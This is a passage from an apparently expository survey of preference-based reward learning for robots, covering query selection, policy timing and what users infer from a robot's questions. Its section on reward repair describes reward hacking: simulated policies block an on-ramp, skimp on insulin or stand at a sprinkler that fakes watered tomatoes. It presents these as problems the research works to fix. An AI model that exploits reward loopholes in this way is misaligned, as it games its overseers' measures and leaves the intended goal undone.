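| What the state includes | Possible runs under deterministic stationary policies | Different numbers of washes |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the robot is at the sink | 2 | 2 |
| The number of dishes washed so far | 5 | 5 |
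| The step number | 16 | 5 |

If the policy depends only on the number of dishes washed, it can produce every division of the work, but always with the washing first. Once the robot starts drying, the count stops changing, so the policy keeps choosing to dry. A designer could use this smaller set of behaviours to learn how the user would divide the work, but would need the step number to ask about order as well.

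The user can't see a clock inside the program, so the interface should show whatever the policy uses, such as a countdown next to each clip or a visible stack of washed dishes. A clip cut from the middle of a longer run needs to show when in the run it starts. In the corridor, the words "two steps remaining" would be enough to explain why the robot went left, and would help the user and the robot judge the clips by the same deadline. However, a counter gives the user one more thing to watch, and it is not known whether it makes the questions easier to answer.

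Sometimes letting the policy depend on time isn't enough either. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes a person who can reach the same choice by two routes, one that has already paid €1,000 and one that has paid nothing. The choice is between €50 for certain and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. Lazzati and Metelli expect most people to take the certain money if they have nothing so far, and to gamble if they already have €1,000.

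Suppose the gamble pays off half the time and the person values money by the square root of their total. Someone with nothing compares √50 = 7.1 with an average of 6.1 for the gamble, and takes the €50. Someone with €1,000 compares √1050 = 32.4 with an average of 32.8, and gambles. The choice comes at the same step on both routes, so neither a stationary nor a time-dependent policy can reproduce this behaviour. The policy has to depend on how much money the person has collected.

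Lazzati and Metelli prove that ignoring the amount collected so far can substantially reduce expected utility. They construct a task, with rewards of at most 1 per step, in which the best policy achieves an expected utility 0.5 higher than any policy based only on the state and the step. They also asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a five-step task for each state, step and amount collected, and ten gave answers that depended on the amount. The group was small and described their choices in advance, but the result suggests that even a time-dependent policy can be too simple a model of how people act.

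The same remedy works here, with the running total of rewards added to the state. The number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so Lazzati and Metelli round the rewards to keep it manageable.

### When the person changes

The person teaching the robot may also change over time. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) studied users who are still learning a task while they demonstrate it. Their simulated users updated their policies only between runs.

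Giles and Chan found that a learner can reveal more about its preferences than an expert can. In their simplest example, one button usually gives an apple and the other usually gives a banana. An expert who wants apples presses the apple button more often, so a program can infer the preference. The less reliable the buttons are, the less reason the expert has to favour either one. If each button gives each fruit half the time, the expert's choices reveal nothing about which fruit they want.

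A learner who doesn't know how the buttons work presses one at random, so the first run is uninformative. In the second run, the learner tends to press the same button again if they liked the fruit and switch if they didn't. A program that sees the fruit and the next press can infer the preference even when the buttons are completely unreliable.

The researchers built a second task in which an expert would behave identically under four different reward functions. After five hundred runs from the expert, the program couldn't distinguish between the four. With a fairly consistent learner, it became almost certain of the right one.

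The advantage depends on how carefully the user chooses. In a five-by-five grid with 25 possible reward functions, the learner was more informative than the expert when both acted quite randomly, but less informative when both chose carefully.

The program must also assume the right kind of user. When it treated a learner as an expert, or an expert as a learner, it assigned the true reward function a probability only slightly above the initial 4%, even after 181 runs. Its inferences were worst in the early runs. Getting the details of the learning process wrong usually did much less harm than ignoring learning.

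Like the viewer in the corridor, the program assumes a fixed rule, so it misreads behaviour that follows a changing one. But the users were all simulated, and they gave demonstrations instead of answering queries. Giles and Chan mention that people who rank examples may also be learning at first, which would be a reason to let them practise before the robot records their answers.

Preferences can also shift during a single interaction. A calm driver may let one car merge and then, after a second car cuts in aggressively, refuse to let in a third. If the robot asks about each situation separately, the driver's answers seem to contradict each other, and a program that assumes a single reward function will treat some of them as errors.

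Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, designed a type of query for this situation. Each query has three parts:

1. The robot shows a clip without asking anything, to put the user in a particular situation.
2. It shows two ways in which the clip could continue, and the user picks one.
3. It shows two ways in which the chosen run could continue, and the user picks again.

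The model gives the user two moods, each with its own reward weights. The features of the previous clip determine the probability of each mood, and the probability of an answer averages over both:

P(A) = P(mood 1) × P(A, given the weights for mood 1) + P(mood 2) × P(A, given the weights for mood 2)

For example, suppose an impatient user would choose to overtake with probability 0.88 and a calm user with probability 0.12. If a clip of aggressive merging makes impatience 70% likely, the chance that the user picks overtaking is 0.65. If a peaceful clip makes impatience only 10% likely, the chance is 0.20. The program learns both sets of weights and the weights that describe what changes the user's mood.

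Basu and colleagues used volume removal to choose queries from a database of 10,000 generated at random. With five simulated users who answered without error, the program learned the weights for one of the two moods faster with active selection than with random selection. It could also learn from users who made errors, but it was slow to learn what changed their mood. It learned the weights for a mood faster when the user was in that mood more often.

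The researchers then tested the method with ten people. They first learned a general model from 50 queries and used it as the starting point for each participant. Participants rated driving based on their learned weights significantly higher than driving based on altered versions of those weights. Their ratings did not depend significantly on the mood the opening clip was meant to create.

The weights for the two moods were almost the same, and average rewards differed by only 6 to 12% for each person. The study therefore supports the learned driving style but provides no evidence that the participants' preferences shifted. Basu and colleagues suggest that legal driving leaves little room for two different styles, and that their simulation may not have been realistic enough to make anyone angry.

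## Which policies should supply the examples while the robot is still learning?

A robot that learns by trial and error keeps producing new runs, which it can use as examples in its questions. Each answer changes the reward estimate, the new estimate changes the policy, and the policy determines which runs the robot can show next. The user can't judge any part of the task that the policy never reaches.

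### Why the questions have to keep up with the policy

In Akrour and colleagues' 2011 method, the robot demonstrates a new policy, and an expert ranks it against earlier ones. From the rankings, the program learns to estimate how highly the expert would rate other policies. It then searches for one with a high estimate for the robot to demonstrate next.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to neural networks that learned Atari games and simulated robot tasks from comparisons of short clips. They normally spread the questions throughout training, but they also tested a version that asked every question near the start, with the game's own score supplying the answers. In Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it played endless rallies that repeated the same moves.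 The early clips came from a policy that could barely play, so the reward network learned only part of what mattered, and no later answers corrected it as the policy improved and reached new situations.

### Asking about what the robot does now

Even a program that asks throughout training can show outdated examples. Many programs store the robot's past runs and choose clips from the whole store, often the pairs on which several reward networks disagree most. Researchers had noticed that clips chosen this way often did little better than random ones. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) explain that the selected clips often show behaviour that the current policy is unlikely to produce. For example, an arm that now reaches the mug but knocks it over needs feedback on its grip, so an answer about two early attempts that missed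 the mug will not help.

They support the explanation with a bound on how badly the program can misjudge its current policy:

error in the policy's value ≤ (average reward error where the policy goes) / (1 − γ) + (error in training the value estimate)

Here γ is the discount factor. If it is 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 per step contributes at most 1 to the total. Reward errors in situations that the policy never visits do not appear in the bound. But the bound covers only the current policy, and a reward function that is accurate in the situations this policy visits can still be inaccurate for a better policy that visits others.

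Their method, query-policy alignment or QPA, makes three changes:

- It draws pairs of clips at random from the most recent runs, usually the last ten.
- It takes half of the experience for training the policy from those same runs.
- It cuts each pair of clips that the user has compared into 20 pairs of slightly shorter clips, and reuses the answer for all of them.

The table gives average results over five training runs. PEBBLE and SURF are earlier methods that choose clips from the whole store by disagreement, and SURF also lets the program label some extra pairs itself. The agent in the last column trained on the true reward.

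| Simulated task | Answers | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged walking | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid standing | 5,000 | 28 | 45 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Opening a door (% success) | 3,000 | 80 | 50 | 84 | 100 |

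Results varied widely between runs. In four-legged walking, QPA's standard deviation was about 300 points, so its lead there is uncertain. The choice of clips seems to matter on its own, because PEBBLE improved considerably in three tasks when Hu and colleagues changed only that. Drawing 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole store made QPA worse. Using only a few recent runs also has a drawback, because the two clips are then more likely to look alike.

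A program with access to the true reward gave all these answers. In a small additional test, two people from the research team answered 100 questions about the running cheetah, and QPA again learned faster than PEBBLE. The cheetah trained on human answers also ran more naturally than a cheetah trained on answers based only on speed, which sometimes rolled over.

QPA depends on the policy to find new behaviour. The underlying training method rewards the policy for acting somewhat randomly, and performance got worse when the researchers removed that reward. Without enough exploration, a robot that asks only about its current behaviour could keep refining a poor policy.

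### A new run against an old one

As a policy settles, its runs become more alike, and a user who compares two of them has little to choose between. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, therefore compare the newest policy with the one before it. Each round has four steps:

1. The program estimates the reward weights from all the answers so far and adds random noise, with more noise where the estimate is less certain.
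2. It computes a policy that is best for the noisy weights. It also adds noise to its estimates of future reward, so that the robot tries things it would otherwise overlook.
3. The robot runs this policy once and the previous round's policy once.
4. The program asks the user to compare the two runs only if plausible reward functions disagree enough about them.

To measure the disagreement, the program repeatedly draws two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, from its current distribution:

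disagreement = average of | [R₁(A) − R₁(B)] − [R₂(A) − R₂(B)] |

In the mug example, with the three candidate users equally likely, the pair with features (2, 0) and (0, 1) has a disagreement of 1.33, while the easy pair, (1, 1) and (0, 0), has 0.18. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot would ask about the first pair and skip the second. Two identical runs have a disagreement of zero, so the robot never asks about them. Unlike information gain, this measure does not subtract the user's own uncertainty about the answer.

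The threshold sets the balance between questions and mistakes. Wu and Sun measure mistakes by the total shortfall: how far the two policies in each round fall below the best one, added up over all rounds. (Theorists call this regret too, but it is a property of the whole learning process, unlike the regret of a clip.) If learning lasts T rounds, the shortfall grows roughly as T^(1−β) and the number of questions as T^(2β), where the designer can set β anywhere from 0 to ½. For 10,000 rounds, ignoring all other factors, this gives:

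| β | Total shortfall | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1 |
| ¼ | 1,000 | 100 |
| ½ | 100 | 10,000 |

An earlier proof by Sekhari and colleagues implies that no method can achieve a better trade-off in every problem. But the other factors are large and include high powers of the number of features, so the table shows how the quantities grow and cannot predict how many questions a real robot would ask. The proof for this algorithm also requires that both the rewards and the way the world responds to actions are linear in known features.

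### Choosing the pairs before any answers

Both approaches keep a person on call throughout training. In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) instead collect all the examples first. Their robot explores until it has an accurate model of how the world responds to its actions. The program uses this model to choose pairs of policies that differ in as many ways as possible, and the robot runs each pair. The user answers only after all the pairs have been run, and several people could share the work. Because the examples do not depend on anyone's wishes, the robot can reuse them for a user who wants something else.

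The program chooses each pair of policies by a score:

score = xᵀ V⁻¹ x

Here x is the difference between the two policies' expected features. V is a multiple of the identity matrix plus the sum of x xᵀ over all pairs already chosen, so a pair scores low if earlier pairs differ in the same direction.

For example, in the kitchen, the person route has features (3, 0), the laptop route has (0, 3) and the compromise has (2, 2). V starts as the identity matrix.

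| Round | Person or laptop | Person or compromise | Laptop or compromise | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 5 | 5 | Person or laptop |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.74 | Person or laptop |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.62 | Person or compromise |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.53 | Laptop or compromise |

The program first chooses the pair that differs most. After choosing that pair twice, it switches to the comparisons with the compromise route, even though nobody has answered a question yet.

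Zhan and colleagues prove that the number of answers needed grows with the square of the number of features and does not depend on how many states the world has. Halving the acceptable shortfall of the final policy requires four times as many answers. The number also grows exponentially with the largest possible total reward, because when one run is far better than the other, the user will almost certainly choose it, and the robot learns little from that choice about how much better it is. The researchers reduce this problem in a variant where the user compares single actions.

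The robot here asks every question before it trains the final policy, much as in the test that produced the endless Pong rallies. The clips in that test came from one barely trained policy, whereas this program picks policies for their variety. The program also assumes that the reward is a linear function of known features, so it can apply the user's answers to situations the user has not seen, which a neural network is not guaranteed to do.

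The weak point is the search for the best pair. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, object that finding the highest-scoring pair among all possible policies is computationally intractable, even in problems small enough to write out as a table. They collect runs first and then score only those. Their program works in batches:

1. It trains a policy for its current best estimate of the reward, and keeps that policy as the standard for the batch.
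2. In each round, it adds noise to the estimate, trains another policy, and collects one run from each of the two policies.
3. The batch ends when the collected pairs would increase the determinant of V, a single number that summarises the information gathered, by a fixed factor.
4. The program picks the pair that increases the determinant most, then the next, and so on. It stops when the chosen pairs are worth as much as asking about every collected pair once.

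Step 4 is an example of optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics that deals with choosing measurements before making them. Adding a pair multiplies the determinant by 1 plus the score in the formula above, so the program ranks pairs of runs as Zhan and colleagues rank pairs of policies. If many of the collected pairs are nearly alike, a few well-chosen ones can replace them. The user can answer a whole batch at once, and the number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

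The design can pick the same pair more than once, although a person's second answer to it would add little.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the method on balancing a pole on a simulated cart, with answers generated from the task's own reward. Over ten runs, it performed about as well as training on the true reward and needed far fewer questions than the versions that asked about every pair. In theory, the worst case still requires about as many questions as there are rounds, so the saving depends on the task. The method also trains a new policy in every round, which could take a long time on harder tasks.

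### When the robot cannot try anything new

Sim-OPRL is the name that Pace and colleagues give to their method of simulating plausibly best policies in a model learned from recordings. It uses its uncertainty in opposite ways when it asks and when it acts. For a question, a policy qualifies if it might turn out to be best. For the final policy, the program assumes the worst and maximises

predicted reward − uncertainty about the reward − uncertainty about the model

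The recordings limit how much the answers can improve the policy. For questions that use recorded runs, Pace and colleagues prove that the final policy's shortfall is at most the sum of two terms. The first depends on the model and shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of recorded steps. The second depends on the reward and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of answers. Four times as many answers would therefore halve the second term but leave the first unchanged.

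The first term is multiplied by a measure of coverage, which can be as large as the highest ratio between how often the best policy visits a situation and how often that situation appears in the recordings. If the best policy spends 10% of its time in a situation that makes up 1% of the recordings, the ratio for that situation is 10. If the recordings never include the situation, the ratio is infinite and puts no limit on the measure.

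### Comparing a suspicious policy with a trusted one

Designers often have a rough reward function already. The danger is reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score in a way the designer never intended. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proposes to keep the rough function and use preferences to correct it. The method, Preference-Based Reward Repair or PBRR, also needs a reference policy, such as an old controller or an imitation of a few demonstrations. It repeats four steps:

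1. Train a policy that maximises the current reward function.
2. Run this policy and the reference policy several times each.
3. Ask the user to compare each run of one policy with each run of the other.
4. Learn a correction from all the answers so far and add it to the designer's original reward.

If the current reward has a loophole, the policy in step 1 is likely to find it, and the reference run beside it gives the user something more sensible to prefer. The answer still leaves two ways to correct the reward. The program can raise the score of the run the user preferred or lower the score of the other one. PBRR leans towards lowering, because most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that are too generous to some behaviour. It minimises

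misfit to the answers + λ₁ × (corrections to both runs, where the original reward ranked them correctly) + λ₂ × (corrections to the preferred run, where it ranked them wrongly)

The formula uses the square of each correction's total over the run. In the experiments, λ₁ and λ₂ shrank as the number of correctly ranked pairs grew, so the program could eventually make other corrections if the answers required them.

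Suppose an arm can take four routes, and the designer's reward is badly wrong about the one over the laptop.

| Route | Designer's reward | What user 1 wants | What user 2 wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Wide of the table | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Behind the chair | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Reference route | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The arm first goes over the laptop. Both users prefer the reference route, so the program lowers the laptop route's score to below 3. The arm then goes wide of the table, which is the best route for user 1, found after one answer. User 2 also prefers it to the reference route, but the designer's reward already ranked it higher, so the program changes nothing and the arm never tries the route behind the chair, which user 2 would like best. The paper uses similar small examples to show that PBRR can repair a reward with a single answer, or stop at a policy that beats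 the reference but isn't the best. With randomly chosen pairs and the same update, user 1's robot would need two questions on average, and with 100 routes it would need 50.

The researchers tested PBRR in four simulated environments from earlier work on reward hacking.

| Task | What the policy did under the flawed reward | Reference policy | Answers per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting lockdown rules in a pandemic | Kept strict lockdowns when infections were low | Imitation of real governments | 6,241 |
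| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | Saved money at the expense of health | Imitation of a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Steering self-driving cars onto a highway | Blocked the on-ramp to keep highway traffic fast | Imitation of a model of human drivers | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | Stood at a sprinkler that made dry tomatoes look watered | Waters only a few tomatoes | 361 |

A program simulated all the answers by computing the total true reward of each run and applying the Bradley–Terry rule. For the insulin task, it compared thirds of a run. There are many answers because the simulated user compares every possible pair, so 79 runs of each policy give 79 × 79 = 6,241 comparisons.

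Some of the baselines learned a reward function from scratch. One learned a correction as Cao and colleagues do, asking about runs of the current policy on which its networks disagreed. Others kept the learned policy close to the reference policy, with or without learning from preferences.

After two rounds of questions, PBRR performed substantially better than every baseline in three tasks and matched the best baseline in the fourth, traffic. By the end, it matched or beat every baseline in all four tasks, and its policies outperformed the reference policy in each. With nine training runs per method, its lead over each baseline was statistically significant in at least one round in every task except traffic. No baseline was significantly better than PBRR once the questions had begun.

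The tomato task shows how the other methods went wrong. The method that drew its queries only from the current policy kept comparing runs that headed for the sprinkler. Its simulated user preferred the runs that passed more tomatoes on the way, so the program raised the reward for those few tomatoes and never explored the rest of the grid. Current-policy queries carry this risk when the policy explores too little. After about 1,800 answers, the method that learned from scratch had learned that being at a tomato was good, and its agent stayed at one.

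PBRR itself failed in a similar way when the researchers removed the two penalties. The program then raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did, and the agent copied that policy by watering only a few tomatoes. When the researchers added the penalties to the other correction methods, those methods still learned more slowly than PBRR in every task except traffic.

Further tests varied what PBRR starts with:

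- **A random reference policy.** Results hardly changed, which suggests that the reference policy needs to behave differently from the current policy more than it needs to behave well.
- **A reward that is too harsh on good behaviour.** PBRR still worked, though it needed more answers in the tomato task.
- **A random reward function.** PBRR did not reach near-optimal performance in the tomato task. The designer's reward has to contain some information about the goal.
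- **Less reliable answers.** A 10% increase in the noise setting made no difference in the tomato task. Doubling it made performance worse. At that level, a comparison that the simulated user had previously got right 90% of the time came out right only 75% of the time.
- **Pairs from the current policy alone.** Using these for half of the questions slowed early learning in the tomato and pandemic tasks, but eventually gave a better result in the pandemic.

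In the insulin task, performance got worse when a new policy trained on the repaired reward for much longer than the policies had trained during the repair.

The paper also proves that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that users judge regret without error, that they compare every possible pair of runs, and that the corrected reward agrees with all their answers. The experiments met none of these conditions in full.

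The main obstacle to using PBRR with people is the number of answers it needs. At ten seconds each, 361 answers would take an hour and 6,241 would take more than 17 hours. Most tasks needed several rounds. The researchers simulated the answers partly because collecting so many from experts would have cost too much.

### What each approach takes for granted

| Source of the examples | What has to cover the task | What the robot runs while learning | Answers |
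|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | The policy's own exploration | Whatever it has learned so far, mistakes included | 60 to 10,000 in tests, spread over training |
| Newest policy and the previous one | Random noise in the reward estimate | Policies that may be poor because of the noise | Fewer with a higher threshold, at the cost of more mistakes |
| Policy pairs chosen in advance | An accurate model and the right features | Anything that differs, whether or not anyone would want it | All at once, growing with the square of the number of features |
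| Collected runs, then optimal design | The noisy policies that produced the runs | The same noisy policies | In batches, with savings that depend on the task |
| Simulated runs from recorded data | The recordings | Nothing new | 4 to 225 on average in tests |
| Current policy and a reference policy | The designer's reward and the contrast between the policies | Policies that exploit errors in the reward | 361 to 6,241 per round in tests |

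For a physical robot, the choice may depend on the third column. Comparing the current policy with a reference policy works because the current policy finds loopholes, but a real arm exploiting one could carry coffee over the laptop until someone objects. A trusted reference policy makes only one of the two examples in each question safe. Running the other in simulation removes the danger, provided the simulator reproduces the loophole.

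The policies also differ in whether they can depend on time within a run. Wu and Sun allow a separate rule for each time step, as do Zhan and colleagues. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use stationary policies in a task without a fixed end.

Almost every number in the last column is far higher than the ten or twenty questions a household user might answer. Most of these methods have to learn a reward for every situation a policy might meet, often with a neural network. With so few answers, the robot needs either a short list of features that already describe what the user cares about or a reward function that is nearly right before the first question.

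## What does the user learn from the robot's questions?

Someone who answers ten questions about a robot arm watches at least twenty motions and will probably draw conclusions from them. They may form an opinion of what the robot already knows about their preferences, or of how it will act once it works alone. They may also discover what they themselves want. Information gain does not account for any of this.

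### What the robot already knows

*Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot arm that puts away dishes. It has learned from earlier answers where to stack them, but not how high above the table to carry them. The most informative question might compare a run that stays low and stacks the dishes with one that stays high and never stacks them. The robot learns about height from the answer, but the user, having seen the second run, may conclude that the robot still doesn't know where the dishes go.

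To predict such conclusions, the researchers model what the user thinks the robot has learned. They first summarise the robot's knowledge by drawing many weight vectors from its belief, finding the best trajectory for each, and calculating the mean and standard deviation of every feature across those trajectories. In the dishes example, distance from the stack might have a mean and standard deviation of 0, because the robot would always stack the dishes. Height might have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, because the robot is still unsure about it.

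The user can't see this summary and has to infer it from the questions. The model assumes that people expect a robot's questions to resemble what it has learned:

P(question, if the robot's summary is z) ∝ exp(−(distance between the question's summary and z)²)

The model summarizes each question by the mean and standard deviation of each feature across the trajectories shown. It then applies Bayes' rule to compute the user's belief about the robot. Only the last few questions are included, on the assumption that people forget the earlier ones.

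Suppose the user considers two possibilities equally likely. Either the robot knows where to stack the dishes, as in the summary above, or it is unsure about that too, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5 for the distance from the stack. The table shows what the user would conclude from two kinds of question, if the scaling constant in the formula is the same for both possibilities.

| Question | Heights | Distances from the stack | Belief that the robot knows where to stack, after one question | After three |
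|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both runs stack the dishes | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 and 0 | 62% | 82% |
| Only one run stacks them | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 38% | 18% |

The first question gives the user the right idea, but its heights are closer together, so the user's choice is less reliable evidence about height. Habibian and colleagues therefore combine the two aims in one score:

score = information gain + λ × (user's belief in the robot's true summary after seeing the question)

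With λ at zero, the robot considers only its own learning. The researchers recommend starting with λ = 1. A question that scores well on both terms shows one run that stays low and another that starts high and comes down to stack the dishes. As the robot learns, the information gain of its questions shrinks towards zero but the second term, which λ weights, does not, so the questions gradually become a way to show the user what the robot has learned. The proof assumes that users have fixed preferences and answer without error.

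In simulations with 100 users, the user found out no more about the robot's learning from purely informative questions than from random ones, and the robot learned no faster from purely revealing questions than from random ones. Choosing questions by the combined score worked about as well as the better method on each measure. But the simulated users interpreted questions exactly as the model assumes, so only studies with people can show whether people do the same.

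In an online study, 50 people watched videos of purely revealing questions and rated how well the robot understood each of three preferences. They correctly gave lower ratings for the preferences the robot was still uncertain about (p < 0.001). A second group of 50 people understood questions that varied two uncertain features at once just as well as questions that varied one at a time.

The researchers then compared the combined score with pure information gain on a real Fetch arm. Ten people answered eight questions from each method in each of three tasks. Participants found the questions chosen with the combined score easier to answer, more revealing, and better focused on what the robot was unsure about (p < 0.01 for each). They gave similar ratings to the final behaviours the robot learned with the two methods.

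Another ten people took part in two further tests. In the first, the program secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After twelve combined questions, participants could tell that the robot had learned which shelf to use but not which cup. After twelve informative questions, they were unsure about everything, including what the robot had learned correctly. In the second test, participants could stop at any time and put the robot to work. The robot was usually ready after two to four questions. With combined questions, participants stopped after about six. With informative questions, they never felt confident enough to stop, so they answered all twelve.

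The combined questions therefore saved people about half the work, even though the robot learned no faster from them. Efficient questions save the user time only if someone knows when to stop asking. The robot can apply its own stopping rule, but a user who can't tell what it has learned would have to trust that rule.

A revealing question can show the user that the robot is confidently wrong without letting them correct it. If both runs stack the dishes neatly in the wrong cupboard, choosing between them won't fix the mistake, so the interface needs another way for the user to object. An explanation in words can also tell the user what a question is about, and Merker and colleagues gave one to some participants.

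### Questions that get better as the robot learns

Users may also judge the robot's progress by whether the options it shows them improve. When the robot chooses those options by information gain, they often don't improve, for reasons Dennler and colleagues explain.

Information gain is highest for questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the user can give easily, so a robot that maximises it tends to choose pairs of trajectories that its current estimate scores equally but that lie far apart. Suppose there are two features, the possible trajectories fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0), and the robot's estimate of the weights is (1, 0). The tied trajectories that lie furthest apart are (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both score 0, halfway between the best score of 1 and the worst of −1. Pairs that tie at a higher score are closer together.

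If the user's true weights are (0.98, 0.20), the estimate is already very good. The robot could produce the trajectory (1, 0), which the user would score at 0.98. Instead, it shows two mediocre motions that the user scores at 0.20 and −0.20. The answer will help refine the second weight, but the user sees no sign that the earlier answers made a difference.

Their alternative, CMA-ES-IG, builds on an established search algorithm called the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES. The program keeps a bell-shaped distribution over the features of promising behaviour, and repeats five steps until the user is done:

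1. It draws a sample of feature vectors from the distribution.
2. It sorts them into clusters of similar vectors, one cluster for each option it will show, and takes the centre of each cluster.
3. The robot shows a trajectory for each centre, and the user ranks them.
4. The program updates its belief about the weights with Bayes' rule.
5. It moves the distribution towards the behaviour that the user ranked highly, and stretches it in directions that seem likely to lead to better behaviour.

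Step 5 improves the options over time, and step 2 keeps them different enough to rank. Ordinary CMA-ES lacks step 2's safeguard: it draws the options straight from the distribution, so they often look alike. The "IG" stands for information gain. *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version of the algorithm as a search for the most informative set within the sample, but already uses clustering as a faster approximation. The 2026 version has only the clustering.

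The researchers simulated 100 users, who each ranked four trajectories 30 times. The table gives the alignment between the true and learned weights, averaged over the 30 rankings.

| Number of features | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Information gain was significantly more accurate than CMA-ES-IG with 4 and 8 features, and significantly less accurate with 16 and 32. The two methods differed far more in the behaviour they showed users. In the 2024 simulations, the trajectories that information gain showed had an average reward of almost exactly 0. With CMA-ES-IG, the average was 0.75 for 8 features, 0.67 for 16 and 0.53 for 32. CMA-ES-IG took about 5 milliseconds to compose a query with 32 features, while information gain took more than 6 seconds.

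A household robot that learns a few weights is closer to the top of the table, where visible progress means some loss of accuracy. The same trade-off appeared in four simulated robot tasks with four features each: landing a spacecraft, driving a car, designing a robot's face, and designing its voice. CMA-ES-IG offered significantly better options in all four, but information gain had slightly higher alignment. Dennler and colleagues report that CMA-ES-IG came within 0.03 of the other methods, a margin they had chosen as too small for users to notice. But their own averages for voice design, 0.80 and 0.85, differ by 0.05.

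Fourteen university students took part in a study of whether people notice the difference. A JACO arm handed them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and a small tabletop robot called Blossom made gestures meant to look happy, sad or angry. Each query contained three trajectories, drawn from 1,000 recorded handovers or 1,500 recorded gestures. Every student used all three methods with both robots, without knowing which method was which.

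| Average rating | CMA-ES-IG | CMA-ES | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot adapts to my answers (0 to 8) | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Easy to use (0 to 8) | 5.5 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Rank among the three (0 = worst, 2 = best) | 1.48 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

CMA-ES-IG did significantly better than both alternatives on adaptation and rank. Its lead on ease of use was significant only over CMA-ES. Under every method, participants could check the robot's progress by pressing an on-screen button that played the trajectory it currently predicted to be best. They still ranked information gain last, which suggests that the options themselves influence how people see the robot.

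The ratings measure participants' impressions of the robot's progress. Dennler and colleagues did not ask participants to say what the robot had learned, as Habibian and colleagues did, or to predict what it would do next. A user who sees the robot get steadily better at handing over a cup might wrongly assume that it can now also hand over a knife.

### How the robot will act

Knowing that a robot favours clearance is not enough to predict which route it will take across a crowded table. Researchers who teach people a robot's policy by example test this skill directly by having participants watch the robot in a few scenes and then predict its path in new ones.

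Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that viewers infer a robot's reward function from its behaviour. In their example, a delivery robot takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud. The viewer can infer that the penalty for crossing mud is at least as large as the penalty for two steps, but it could be far larger. A good second demonstration is a scene in which avoiding the mud would take four extra steps. A viewer who thinks the mud penalty is very large will expect the robot to take the detour. If the penalty is equivalent to three steps, the robot drives straight through the mud, and the viewer learns that the penalty is equivalent to at most four.

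The second demonstration works because it contradicts what the viewer expected. An older method compares the robot's path only with paths that differ from it by a single action at first, which may never occur to the viewer. Lee and colleagues instead choose demonstrations as follows:

1. The program keeps track of the set of reward weights that the viewer could still believe, given the demonstrations so far.
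2. It draws a sample of weights from this set and works out which path a viewer with each belief would expect in every available scene.
3. It compares those paths with what the robot would really do, and shows the scene that would rule out the largest share of the remaining weights.
4. It repeats these steps until no scene would rule out any more.

The same set also measures how hard a prediction is. If few of the weights the viewer could still believe lead to the robot's real path, the viewer will probably predict the wrong path.

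The team recruited 216 people online and analysed the answers of 212. Participants learned three robots' policies from five to seven demonstrations each, then predicted each robot's best path in six new scenes. They knew which features mattered to the robot, but not how much. They got 86% of the easy predictions right, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones, so the measure of difficulty matched well with how hard people found the predictions.

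The new way of choosing demonstrations raised accuracy on hard predictions from 37% to 44% but lowered it on easy ones from 90% to 83%, with no significant effect overall. It also took viewers more mental effort. The researchers suggest that the first few demonstrations may have been too far from what viewers expected.

Another idea from classrooms is to show learners mistakes and have them explain what went wrong. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) tested this with 39 people, who each learned the policies of two robots. Everyone saw the same demonstrations and practice scenes. One group predicted the robot's path in each practice scene, a second group also explained their predictions, and a third saw a wrong path, explained the error and corrected it. The wrong paths were mistakes that many people had made in an earlier study.

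The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the robot's behaviour, straight after the lesson or when 30 participants returned a day or more later. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the tests, while the first group got slightly worse. Narayan describes this as a sign of better retention, but the difference was not statistically significant, and with about 13 people per group the study could have missed a real effect.

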